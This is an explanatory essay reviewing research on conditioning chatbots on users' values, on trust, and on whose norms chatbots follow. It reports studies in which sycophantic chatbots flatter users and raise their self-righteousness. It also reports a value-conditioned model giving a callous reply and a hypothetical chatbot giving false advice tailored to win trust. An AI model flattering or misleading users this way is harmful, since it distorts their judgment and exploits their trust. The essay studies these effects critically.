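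The same statement of values can have a large effect on one chatbot and almost none on another. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet hardly moved, especially when told to reject a value. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 moved moderately, while Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 moved a lot in both directions. All ten models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

Some values were harder to change than others. Conformity barely moved in either direction, and hedonism was easy to raise but not to lower. When Kim and colleagues set five values at once, the one marked "strongly values" dominated the reply, and the rejected values usually weakened but did not reverse. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a similar limit with activation steering, where using more than two values diluted the effect of each. A chatbot may therefore express a person's main priority fairly well but leave out most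 of their value profile.

### Hate, contradiction and trust

These experiments show that giving a chatbot explicit values can change which values its replies express, but they provide much less evidence about whether it reduces biased, hateful or inconsistent speech.

None of the studies counted hateful replies. Sun and colleagues' safety score comes closest, but it covers everything most people condemn, from theft to violence. A Schwartz profile contains no rule against insults, so it can't be expected to prevent them. Conditioning can also make a chatbot nastier. Kim and colleagues told models to answer as someone who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them, then asked whether to give money to charity or buy a luxury. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the money and said, "If those I'm 'close' to can't fend for themselves, that's their problem". Claude 4 Sonnet refused to play the part,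 applying a fixed standard that overrode the stated values. A developer who lets users supply values will need some limit of this kind.

Sun and colleagues gave more attention to contradiction. They tested two forms of consistency by measuring whether a chatbot's reason fitted its answer and whether the chatbot followed an earlier rule when it answered a new question. DialoGPT improved on both.

A stable profile could also reduce inconsistency between conversations by narrowing the mixture of speakers that a model imitates. If a chatbot had wavered on whether Ana should take the job, and her profile made it advise her to take it nearly every time, its answers would seldom conflict. Poole and Jahanbakhsh didn't report how often repeated answers to the same person agreed. Their method could also introduce a new inconsistency, because rewording a question might change which values the first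 model selects as relevant and therefore which two become targets. A value profile also won't prevent a companion chatbot from contradicting itself about biographical facts, such as whether it has children.

None of the studies measured whether users trusted a value-conditioned chatbot more, although Ziems and colleagues give trust as a main reason for caring about a chatbot's morals. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose not to ask people whether a reply reflected their own values, because the answer might depend on other qualities of the reply. The participants who rated values had to ignore whether they agreed with the advice. This is a sensible way to check which values a text expresses, but it doesn't show whether people would want such advice or rely on it.

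## Does trust require a chatbot to respect the user's norms?

Conditioning a chatbot on values is partly a means of earning users' trust. In the introduction to their paper on the Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems and colleagues sketch an argument that leads from trust to the user's own morals:

1. The benefits of a chatbot depend on whether users trust it.
2. Users trust a chatbot if they see competence and integrity in it.
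3. They judge its integrity by how well its conduct fits their own moral sense.
4. Moral sense differs between cultures and between individuals.
5. So a chatbot has to respect the norms of the individual user if that user is to trust it.

Ziems and colleagues nearly state the first four steps, though they write only that integrity "often" shows in this fit. They imply the conclusion when they ask for a framework that captures cultural and personal differences in how people judge a chatbot's morals, and hope for moderation systems that are sensitive to political differences.

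### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The second and third steps draw on a model of trust between people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Lending a friend money without a contract takes trust, but not if, as security, you hold a gold watch worth twice the loan, because then you risk nothing.

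In the model, people trust someone they see as having ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means having the skills for the task, so an accountant may deserve trust with a tax return but not with an angry customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the truster in particular, and not for profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Some people also trust more readily than others.

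A person can have some of the three qualities without the others. Suppose a young employee wonders whether to tell a senior colleague about a serious mistake. The colleague knows the company well and deals honorably with everyone, but may report the mistake because that is best for the company. The employee will confide more easily in someone who also cares about her. Mayer and colleagues hold that a lack of any one quality can undermine trust, but they don't claim that trust always requires all three. A manager who treats most people badly but keeps helping one employee may still win that employee's trust.

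In this model, consistency alone isn't enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but his employees won't want to tell him any. Similarly, a chatbot that was always contemptuous of its users would be consistent, but that wouldn't earn their trust.

Ziems and colleagues left benevolence out of the model of trust and replaced principles that the user finds acceptable with principles that match the user's own. The second change matters more, because people accept many principles they don't share. An atheist, for example, can trust a devout Catholic doctor.

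### Benefits without trust

The first step, that benefits depend on trust, is too strong. A programmer can ask a chatbot for code, test it, and benefit without being vulnerable. Mayer and colleagues would call this cooperation without trust.

People may also follow advice they doubt. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes a pilot test in which people did computer security tasks with a chatbot that gave some bad advice. Some participants did what the chatbot recommended despite their doubts. Another participant stopped trusting it altogether after two pieces of bad advice. These are anecdotes from a pilot, but they show that using a chatbot is poor evidence of trusting it.

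The premise is more plausible for things users can't easily check or take back. Ziems and colleagues have education, health coaching and social support in mind. Someone who doesn't trust a chatbot is unlikely to tell it about a drinking problem, and so is unlikely to get its help with it.

Trust is only beneficial if the chatbot is right. In an experiment on searching for information, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more got more answers right when the chatbot was correct and fewer when it was wrong. When it was wrong, each additional unit of trust was associated with about 31% lower odds of a correct answer. This is a correlation, but a simple explanation is that people with more trust were more inclined to go along with the chatbot, whatever it said.

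### Competence and the missing benevolence

Good evidence supports the part of the second step that concerns competence. After people learned whether a chatbot's answer was correct, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked how willing they would be to use the chatbot again. The average rating was 3.58 after correct answers and 1.76 after incorrect ones, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. Neither the subject of the question nor the labels indicating an answer's reliability made a significant difference.

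People don't always stop listening to an incompetent chatbot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), helpful and unhelpful assistants tried to change people's answers over four practice rounds with feedback. When the helpful assistant disagreed with people, it persuaded them 80% of the time in the first round and 95% in the fourth. The unhelpful assistant's success rate fell from 56% to 35% as people learned from its record. Despite that record, it persuaded people 61% of the time in a final round, probably because they were less sure of their own answers.

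Neither study varied the chatbot's values, so they can't show whether competence matters more than integrity. They do show that a chatbot can gain or lose a lot of goodwill over issues that barely involve its morals.

The omission of benevolence is more awkward. A user might reasonably ask whose benevolence matters, the chatbot's or the company's. If a company earns more the longer people talk to its companion app, the app's warmth is weak evidence that anyone wishes them well. A user could therefore admire the app's stated principles and still distrust it.

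One might also object that the model doesn't apply to chatbots, because Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties who seem to act of their own will. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies that compared people's responses to human and artificial partners that performed equally well. People saw less agency and responsibility in the artificial partners, but relied on them about as much as on the human ones. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly either, although the evidence that they were equal was ambiguous.

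This makes it reasonable to apply the model to chatbots, with some caution about integrity. People can rely on an elevator without any opinion about its principles, and some may rely on a chatbot in a similar way. The paper that proposes the model offers a theory and propositions but doesn't test them.

### Experiments on similar values

The third step, that users judge integrity by how well a chatbot fits their own morals, has received the most direct tests. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) had 89 people aged 22 to 32 imagine rescuing a hostage from a building. Each participant first filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. Five agents then gave advice through a chat window. One expressed the participant's two most important values, the next expressed the third and fourth, and so on down to the two least important. All five reported traces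 of gunpowder and recommended protective gear. An agent expressing security and self-direction, for example, added that the kidnapper should go to the police and that the participant could choose the equipment.

After each piece of advice, participants rated how similar the agent's values were to theirs and how much they trusted it. The two ratings were moderately correlated (Kendall's tau 0.46), and perceived similarity accounted for 31% of the variation in trust. More than 72% of participants chose to take along the agent they had ranked highest on both similarity and trust.

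This evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiment did not vary the agents' similarity to participants as planned. Participants saw the second agent as more similar to them than the first, which was supposed to be the closest match. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore set aside the five categories and analyzed only the ratings. Someone who liked a piece of advice may have rated the agent highly on both trust and shared values, without the values causing the trust.

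Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, did vary the match between the system's values and the user's. Their participants searched 40 sites for threats in a military game. At each site, a recommender system advised them whether to send in an armored robot first. The two values at stake were the soldier's health, which the robot protected, and time, since using it slowed the search.

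They began with a simulation, in which misaligned values reduced trust mainly when threats were common. A little algebra explains why. Suppose the robot costs 10 units of time, and meeting a threat without it costs 10 units of health. A person gives health the weight *w* and time the weight 1 − *w*, and the probability of a threat is *d*. Leaving aside the drone that scans each site beforehand, this person should want the robot if

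w × d > 1 − w, or equivalently w > 1 / (1 + d)

In this example, different values affect trust only when they lead to different advice. People want the robot only if their *w* is above 0.77 when *d* is 0.3, or above 0.59 when *d* is 0.7. A person with a weight of 0.7 and a recommender with a weight of 0.5 therefore agree to go without the robot in the safer town but disagree in the dangerous one.

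The simulation can't establish that people react this way, because the reaction is built into its formula for trust. Trust rises after a recommendation that turns out well by the person's own weights and falls after one that doesn't. If a simulated person starts with two points for trust and two against, trust is 2/4, or 0.5. A good recommendation might add a point in favor, raising trust to 3/5, and a bad one might add a point against, lowering it to 2/5. A recommender with the wrong weights will collect more points against it.

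The test with people is more informative. Each of 24 students played three missions with three recommenders. The first assumed that the student shared its weights. The second learned the student's weights, but kept recommending by its own. The third learned them and adopted them. The averages were:

| Recommender | Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Performance score |
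|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't learn the student's values | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| Learned them but kept its own | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| Learned and adopted them | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

Adopting the student's values raised trust by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The differences in performance were not significant. Students usually had enough information to decide for themselves, and Bhat and colleagues suggest that the students trusted the third recommender because it more often advised what they were going to do anyway. The students also faced only one level of risk, with threats at 23 of the 40 sites, so the claim that shared values matter only under high risk is still supported only by the simulation.

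Evidence from moral choices is mixed. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked people who should receive a donated kidney. Participants were randomly assigned to get no recommendations, recommendations from an AI with ethical values similar to their own, or recommendations from one with dissimilar values. The dissimilar AI changed more decisions overall, but when participants disagreed with the AI, they deferred more often to the similar one.

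Both findings can hold because a dissimilar AI disagrees with the user more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the similar AI disagrees in 10% of cases and changes the user's mind in 40% of those, while the dissimilar AI disagrees in 40% and changes the user's mind in 25% of those. The similar AI then changes 4% of all decisions and the dissimilar AI changes 10%. The similar AI's higher success rate fits the idea that people trust an AI more when it shares their values. It may also reflect which cases they disagree about, since a user and an AI with similar values will mostly disagree about close calls, where it is easy to change one's mind.

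### Personality, understanding and party

Some chatbot studies have looked at related kinds of similarity, such as personality. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) had 150 Americans plan a day in New York with a chatbot whose personality traits were all weak, all moderate or all strong. People trusted the moderate chatbot more than the weak one (medians of 5.90 and 5.35 out of 7). They also trusted a chatbot more the closer its personality was to their own, with a correlation of 0.29. But most users were closest to the moderate chatbot, which people may have preferred for other reasons. After the analysis controlled for which chatbot each person had used, similarity explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust. The study also provides little evidence about values, since a talkative person can have any morals.

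People may also misjudge how well a chatbot understands their values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat with an AI companion over several weeks. A language model then estimated each person's values from the chats. It tended to overestimate how much they cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition. When participants compared two unlabeled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire answers to the one based on the model's estimates. Yet 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, including at least eight who had preferred the questionnaire chart.

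The participants came from the researchers' networks, and believing that AI can understand values isn't the same as trusting it. But the result shows a weakness in the third step. If users judge a chatbot's integrity by how well it seems to fit their values, it can earn their trust by seeming to understand them. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses apparent understanding to mislead people.

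Agreeing with the user doesn't always help, either. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,983 American adults to chatbots that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. In an exploratory analysis, people whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them trusted AI less than those whose own party's chatbot agreed, as the third step would predict. But trust was also lower among people whose chatbot belonged to the other party and agreed with them. Both groups were also less satisfied with their conversations. Users may therefore be suspicious of a chatbot that shares their opinion if that opinion doesn't fit the rest of its character.

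*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with about 2,100 people, found that chatbots were less able to correct people's misconceptions when people saw them as politically biased. This suggests that objecting to a chatbot's principles can make users trust it less, even on matters of fact. That is closer to what Mayer and colleagues proposed than to requiring a chatbot to share its users' values.

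### After a mistake or an insult

If integrity includes consistency, a chatbot that contradicts itself should lose trust, though not all contradictions have the same effect. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which people got to know a friendly chatbot called Drew, which gave them false information. Drew later corrected the error itself for some participants, while others learned of it from a web page or an expert.

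Participants who heard the correction from Drew often took it as a sign of honesty, and one said they hadn't lost any trust. People in the other groups described lasting damage to their trust. One of them decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie", although the same warmth had counted in the chatbot's favor when it gave the correction itself.

Acknowledging an error therefore seems better for trust than sticking to it for consistency. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a chatbot contradicts itself without detecting it, as one did when it claimed to be a stay-at-home mother but said it had no children. Users might see that as dishonesty, or only as poor performance. The model predicts a loss of trust either way, but a company would need to know which interpretation users had made to regain their trust.

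None of these experiments tested a chatbot that insulted its users or endorsed hatred. Ziems and colleagues assert that hurtful replies erode trust, and they very likely do. An insult suggests a lack of benevolence towards its target, whatever moral theory the target holds. If that is the main reason insults destroy trust, a developer can prevent the damage by stopping the insults, without knowing the user's values.

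### Trust scores from language models

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have used language models as stand-ins. In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) told each chatbot in a pair to hold one of Schwartz's values. The chatbots discussed hobbies or a choice of housing, then filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each other. After English conversations about housing, the average trust score was 4.52 out of 5 for pairs with identical values and 2.06 for pairs with the least similar values.

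The third step predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence about people. The models learned from human writing, where friends often think alike and enemies don't, so they could produce these scores by imitating that writing even if people don't respond to chatbots this way. The instructions also reduced each character to a single value, such as hedonism or conformity, and real people are rarely so extreme. And a language model has nothing to lose if its partner lets it down, so its score doesn't reflect the vulnerability that defines trust.

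The results also depend on details with no clear human counterpart. On the same housing task, the gap between identical and least similar pairs was only 0.73 points in Japanese, down from 2.45. Sakamoto and colleagues think this may reflect a cultural emphasis on harmony, but their models also followed instructions about values less well in Japanese.

The choice of model matters too. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared people and models on how political loyalty affects whether a headline seems accurate. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of the human gap in perceived accuracy between headlines that favored a person's own side and those that favored the other side. A Llama model showed no gap. Without human data, a researcher couldn't have known which model better matched people. Running either model a thousand times would only have measured that model more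 precisely. Sakamoto and colleagues themselves call for a test with human participants.

### A trusted chatbot that gives bad advice

A chatbot could detect every user's morals perfectly and answer in accordance with them, yet often be wrong about facts. For example, Nora, who believes that family comes first, might ask whether to guarantee a bank loan for her brother's restaurant. The chatbot praises loyalty and tells her that a guarantor never has to pay while the borrower is alive. Omar, who believes that adults should support themselves, has already guaranteed a similar loan. The chatbot praises independence and tells him that he can cancel the guarantee by letter at any time. Both users could lose their savings by relying on these false statements.

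If the third step is right, Nora and Omar will see integrity in this chatbot. They may well trust it, especially if they know little about loans, but it isn't trustworthy. Trust is the user's attitude, while trustworthiness depends on what the chatbot does for that user.

Matching values can even make matters worse. Suppose Nora follows the chatbot's advice with probability *f*, the advice is right with probability *p*, and following it gains her *G* if it is right and costs her *L* if it is wrong. Her expected benefit is

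f × (p × G − (1 − p) × L)

Matching her morals raises *f* but does not change *p*. Suppose *G* and *L* are both $1,000. If the advice is right 90% of the time, raising *f* from 0.3 to 0.8 increases her expected benefit from $240 to $640. If it is right only 40% of the time, the same change increases her expected loss from $60 to $160.

A defender of value-conditioning can fairly reply that values are sometimes part of what makes advice good. If Nora asks whether she should help her brother at all, an answer that ignores what she cares about is bad even if its facts are all correct. On such questions, matching the user's values more closely makes the chatbot more useful as well as more trusted. But such questions were rare in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's sample of opening messages.

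A chatbot that matches each user's values perfectly could also lose the integrity that the matching was meant to show. If Nora and Omar compare their conversations, they will find that the chatbot praised loyalty to one and independence to the other, and they may conclude that it has no principles. It can avoid this by following a principle that it states openly, such as "I advise people according to their own values, and I tell everyone the same facts." Good divorce lawyers work in a similar way, and clients don't usually think less of them for it.

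### From different morals to individual norms

Few people would dispute the fourth step, that people's morals differ. The corpus's liberal and conservative annotators, for example, weighted loyalty and authority differently. Developers may also differ from their users. Yun and colleagues cite a survey by Maurice Jakesch and others in which people who work on AI put more emphasis on fairness, while the American public gave priority to safety, privacy and performance.

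However, the conclusion doesn't follow from such differences if users only need to find a chatbot's principles acceptable. For example, bluntness could be rated from 0 (always spare people's feelings) to 10 (always say exactly what you think). Carla would like a chatbot at 8 but accepts anything from 5 to 10. Dev would like one at 3 and accepts anything from 1 to 6. A chatbot set at 5.5 is not what either of them would choose, but both can accept it. If Dev accepted nothing above 4, no single setting would be acceptable to both, so the chatbot would have to adapt to each of them or lose one as a user.

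Whether trust requires values tailored to each user thus depends on how much difference people tolerate. The experiments on values measured how trust varies with similarity, but not the point at which a difference becomes unacceptable. That point probably varies with the subject. Many people would tolerate a chatbot that is blunter than they are, but a devout user may not tolerate one that mocks prayer.

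"Respect" is ambiguous too. If a Muslim user asks for a halal recipe, a chatbot can respect his norms by leaving out wine, without believing or pretending to believe that drinking is wrong. Any competent assistant should be able to do this by paying attention to what the user has said. Requiring the chatbot to share his values is a much stronger demand, which the argument doesn't justify.

The five steps therefore fail to show that shared values are necessary for trust. The evidence does suggest that similar values often help, particularly when a lot is at stake and different values would lead to different advice. A chatbot can also earn trust by being right, admitting its mistakes and showing that it is on the user's side. It may be almost necessary that users don't find its principles repugnant, and a single well-chosen standard could meet that condition for many of them.

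Shared values may also matter less as people get to know a chatbot. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before the truster has seen much evidence of benevolence. Ziems and colleagues note that people often probe a new chatbot to find its limits before they trust it. The experiments on similar values lasted a single session or a few short missions, so they tested people at the stage when shared values should have the greatest effect. Someone who has used the same assistant for two years has better evidence, such as whether its past advice turned out to be good.

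## Whose norms a chatbot should follow

Many people will accept a chatbot whose values differ from their own, so the need for trust doesn't determine which norms it should follow. Ziems and colleagues want chatbots to respect users' norms, which can mean that a chatbot adopts each user's norms, keeps a stable character of its own, or follows norms that nearly everyone shares.

The best argument for adopting each user's norms is that users have to live with the results. Poole and Jahanbakhsh object that the usual training on feedback lets a small, central group set one standard for everybody, even for careers and family quarrels, where a helpful answer depends on who is asking. They don't want a chatbot to approve of whatever a user decides, so it could tell a woman who cares most about looking after people, but hasn't called her sick brother for a month, that she is falling short of her own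 standard.

People can get to know and criticize a chatbot that has a stable character. If it takes the same view of honesty in every conversation, journalists can test that view, and users who dislike it can go elsewhere. Such a chatbot can also disagree with a user, as a good friend sometimes does. Anthropic defends a version of this position in its constitution for Claude.

The case for shared norms is that people of every religion and political party use the same few chatbots, and the companies behind them have no mandate to promote a view on issues such as euthanasia. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Yun and colleagues quote, argues that AI should follow fair principles that people can endorse on reflection, even though their moral beliefs vary widely.

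### Three cases

Suppose a landlord who thinks Roma make bad tenants asks a chatbot to write a letter turning down a Roma family without giving the real reason. A chatbot that adopts his norms will write it. One with a stable character will refuse if its developer made that character decent, but stability doesn't guarantee decency, because a chatbot can also be consistently racist.

Shared norms seem to require a refusal too, since most people condemn racial discrimination in general. However, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that Roma face discrimination in much of Europe and that most people in some areas hold anti-Roma views. If "nearly everyone" means nearly everyone in the landlord's town, a norm against turning the family away may not qualify as shared. Gabriel's version handles this case better because the landlord would need a principle that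 the Roma family could also endorse.

In the second case, Ruth believes that only God may end a life, and Piet believes that dying people should decide for themselves. Both ask whether a doctor should be allowed to give a terminally ill patient a lethal drug at the patient's request. A chatbot that adopts users' norms tells Ruth no and Piet yes. One with a stable character gives both the same answer, and if that answer is yes, Ruth may find it repugnant. A chatbot restricted to shared norms can say that patients should get good pain relief and that nobody should pressure them to die. Ruth and Piet will probably both agree with this, but it doesn't answer their question.

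Suppose Ruth asks on Monday, after complaining about politicians who want to legalize euthanasia, and again on Thursday, after visiting an aunt who is dying in terrible pain. A chatbot that infers her norms from her latest messages may say no on Monday and yes on Thursday, although her faith hasn't changed. A questionnaire would reduce this problem. Poole and Jahanbakhsh base personalization on values because a person's values are fairly stable from one situation to another. But if the visit really has changed Ruth's mind, a chatbot that uses a stored profile will keep giving answers based on her old views.

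A chatbot with a stable character, or one that follows shared norms, should give Ruth the same verdict on both days but be gentler on Thursday. A real chatbot might not, because rewording a question or asking for an explanation first can change a model's moral verdict.

### Adapting to users or staying the same

A chatbot with one character will offend some users, but adapting to each user would make it contradict itself from one user to the next. Suppose 70% of users would answer yes to a moral question and 30% would answer no. A chatbot that always says yes is consistent but disagrees with 30% of users. If it instead matches each user's answer, two users picked at random will get opposite answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

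Over many questions, some disagreement is almost unavoidable. If 70% of people hold the majority view on each of ten questions, and their opinions on each are independent, a chatbot that always sides with the majority has a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰) of agreeing with a given user on all ten. The real figure would be higher because people's opinions are correlated, and most people can tolerate some disagreement. Still, a chatbot with firm views on ten controversial subjects will probably say something that a devout or politically committed user can't accept.

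As in Nora and Omar's case, the chatbot can avoid much of the contradiction by stating whose standard it is applying. It could tell both Ruth and Piet, "If only God may end a life, this law is wrong, but if patients may decide for themselves, it is right." This works well when someone wants help thinking a question through, but less well when Ruth asks what the chatbot itself thinks. It then has to decline, repeat her view, or give an answer it would also give Piet.

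### Personalization within limits

One compromise is to let users adjust a chatbot within limits that they can't change. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed such a scheme in 2023, in which governments set the outer limits, companies add their own, and users personalize the chatbot within both. If *A* is the set of acceptable replies and *v* the user's values, the chatbot chooses

reply = the y in A with the highest fit(y, v)

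The letter the landlord wants is outside *A*. The chatbot might instead reply, "I can't help you turn them down for being Roma, but I can help you write income and reference checks that apply to every applicant." Ruth's and Piet's answers are both inside *A*, so the chatbot can give each of them advice that fits their beliefs.

The outcome then depends on what *A* contains. Excluding racial discrimination is easy to defend. But suppose a man wants marriage advice based on the belief that wives should obey their husbands. Many religious couples hold some version of this belief, so excluding it would impose the developer's morals on them, but including it could help a husband control his wife. A developer might let the chatbot discuss a couple's faith on the faith's own terms but not help the man monitor his wife's phone, though this would also be a moral judgment.

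### Three kinds of pluralism

Another family of compromises tries to represent disagreement instead of averaging it away. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review this research and distinguish three aims, which would lead to different replies about euthanasia:

- **Overton pluralism** covers the range of views that people actually hold and defend. It takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions acceptable in public debate. A reply might be: "Supporters say that dying patients should control their own death. Many opponents think that killing is always wrong, or fear that sick people will feel pressure to die. Others would allow it only in the last weeks of life."
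- **Steerable pluralism** follows a perspective that someone has specified. If Ruth asks for the Catholic view, the chatbot might say: "The Church teaches that deliberately ending a patient's life is wrong, even at the patient's request, but patients may refuse burdensome treatment."
- **Distributional pluralism** reproduces how often people in some population give each answer. If 60% say yes, 30% say no and 10% are undecided, the chatbot should reply "Yes, with safeguards" in about 60% of conversations.

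Wu and Bodhwani write the distributional aim as a formula. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a population *g*, the model's probabilities should approximate those of the people:

P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_human(y | x, g)

This is useful in a model that simulates a survey, but strange in an adviser. With the invented percentages above, Ruth would have a 54% chance of getting different answers on Monday and Thursday. In a town where 60% of people would turn away a Roma family, the chatbot would recommend doing so in 60% of conversations. It would make more sense to report the percentages in a single reply.

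A model can also match a population's overall answers while misrepresenting the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes. A model that swaps these two percentages still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

Steerable pluralism means adopting norms on request, so it has the same problem with the landlord. Overton pluralism works best for Ruth and Piet, since both can get the same reply and find their own view in it. Someone must still decide which views to include, and a list of opinions can frustrate a person who has to make a decision soon.

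Current methods achieve these aims only partly. Zheng and colleagues tested their system, VISPA, in all three modes on general benchmarks, using a Llama 2 model that is now old. VISPA covered 30.3% of the reference values in Overton mode and followed the requested perspective 37.3% of the time in steerable mode. A rival method based on role-playing did about equally well, at 30.0% and 37.7%. VISPA matched the distribution of human answers better, with a distance of 0.25 compared with 0.38 for the role-playing method (0 is a perfect match).

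Overton pluralism has also received the least careful study. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that specified both a pluralistic aim and a real group of people to measure it against. These papers covered 38 combinations of aim and group. Only four of the combinations concerned Overton pluralism, and none of those four compared countries or subgroups. The review doesn't cover the whole field, but it suggests there is little evidence on whether a chatbot's range of views includes those of, say, young Muslims or rural Americans.

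### What agreement does to users

A chatbot that adopts a user's norms can still criticize the user for breaking them. But it may become sycophantic, because it often has to guess those norms from the user's account of what happened, and people tend to describe their own conduct as justified.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides some of the best evidence of the harm this can do. In one experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. They then answered questions on scales of about seven points. The table shows the difference that sycophancy made, after the researchers adjusted for demographics, personality and attitudes towards AI:

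| Rating | Effect of sycophancy, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.06 | 0.81 to 1.30 |
| Likelihood of repairing the conflict | −0.51 | −0.78 to −0.25 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.38 | 0.20 to 0.56 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.51 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| Trust in its performance | +0.30 | 0.14 to 0.47 |
| Moral trust | +0.31 | 0.12 to 0.51 |

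The chatbot probably caused the difference between the groups. Some participants may have been in the right, but each was randomly assigned a chatbot, so both groups should have contained about as many such people. The main limitation is that the researchers recorded only what people intended to do, so the experiment can't show how many actually failed to make up with a friend.

Participants had more moral trust in the chatbot that took their side, even though it made them more self-righteous. This suggests that trust is an unreliable guide to good values. A developer who tuned a chatbot to maximize users' trust could end up with one that flatters them.

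Steve Rathje and colleagues reported similar effects in politics in 2025. After short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. They also tended to see that chatbot as unbiased and a chatbot that challenged them as biased. So a chatbot that told Ruth no and Piet yes might push their views further apart while each considered it neutral.

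### Guessing what a user values

A chatbot has to know someone's norms to follow them. The easiest method is to guess them from the person's group, which risks stereotyping. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite research by Shibani Santurkar and others, who found that models reflected the opinions of some demographic groups poorly even when the researchers explicitly asked for those opinions. Wu and Bodhwani think group labels are better for checking whose views a model gets wrong than for assuming what any member of the group believes.

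Guessing from past conversations is more personal, but it can go wrong in similar ways. In an example from Yun and colleagues' study, a model had to answer as one of the participants would. It concluded that this person hadn't voted, because they had complained about being bored at work on election day. Participants objected when the model made too much of something they had mentioned in passing, missed cultural nuances or relied on stereotypes. They most readily accepted its imitations when it matched both the content and the strength of their opinions.

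A correct guess about a user's values can be more worrying than a wrong one. The participants' chats covered 110 topics on average, and some touched on substance use and personal fears. Yun and colleagues cite research by Robin Staab and others showing that language models can infer sensitive personal details from harmless-looking text almost as well as people can, at a fraction of the cost. A company that inferred its users' values would therefore have a record of their probable religion and politics, which an advertiser or a government might want.

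Using a questionnaire is more honest, since users know what they are disclosing, but few people will answer 57 questions before asking for advice. A chatbot could also ask Ruth, when the subject comes up, whether she wants an answer based on her faith. She could say no, and the chatbot would not need a stored profile to ask.

### The Delphi dispute

Applying one moral standard to everyone avoids profiling users, but somebody has to supply the standard. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to learn one from ordinary people's judgments. Liwei Jiang and colleagues described their model, Delphi, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), and let the public put moral questions to it on a website. They had trained it on descriptions of situations, each paired with a human judgment, so that it could predict the judgment *j* for a new situation *s*:

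p(j | s)

Delphi's verdict on "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon" was "you shouldn't". Its verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which Talat and colleagues call a medical judgment rather than a moral one.

Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging moral judgments. They cite a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging worked there because the ox had a weight that anyone could check, but without such a check on moral questions, it tends to reproduce the majority's view. Many Americans once accepted slavery, and a Delphi trained on their judgments would probably have labeled it acceptable. Delphi's actual training data came largely from Reddit, and the annotators whose backgrounds were known were mostly white North Americans.

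Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi only describes what people think. In their view, an output such as "It's wrong" prescribes how users should behave, whatever the developers intended. This makes diversity in the training data a problem, because a single verdict can't express opposing views the way a survey can.

Their third objection is that nobody is responsible for Delphi's verdicts. The crowdworkers could answer for their own judgments, but they have no control over how Delphi recombines them, and Delphi isn't an agent that anyone can hold to account. A person who disagrees with a verdict therefore has nobody to argue with, even though societies improve their morals largely through argument. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a later study of Delphi, notes a related criticism from Talat and others that some attempts to train ethical models mix conflicting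 values without stating which ones they encode.

Delphi's developers replied that it was a research prototype for exploring the promise and limits of modeling moral judgments, and they warned people on their website not to use its output as advice. In a later version of their paper, they argue that AI systems with millions of users already make decisions with moral consequences, so researchers can't wait until people settle their moral disagreements. They concede that Delphi has pervasive biases and inconsistencies. They also tested it on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and collected more judgments for a second version, Delphi+.

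The reply is convincing about the need for research but doesn't answer the objection to verdicts. "It's wrong" sounds like a ruling even with a disclaimer next to it. Delphi could have answered much of this objection by naming its source, as in "Most American crowdworkers would probably call this wrong."

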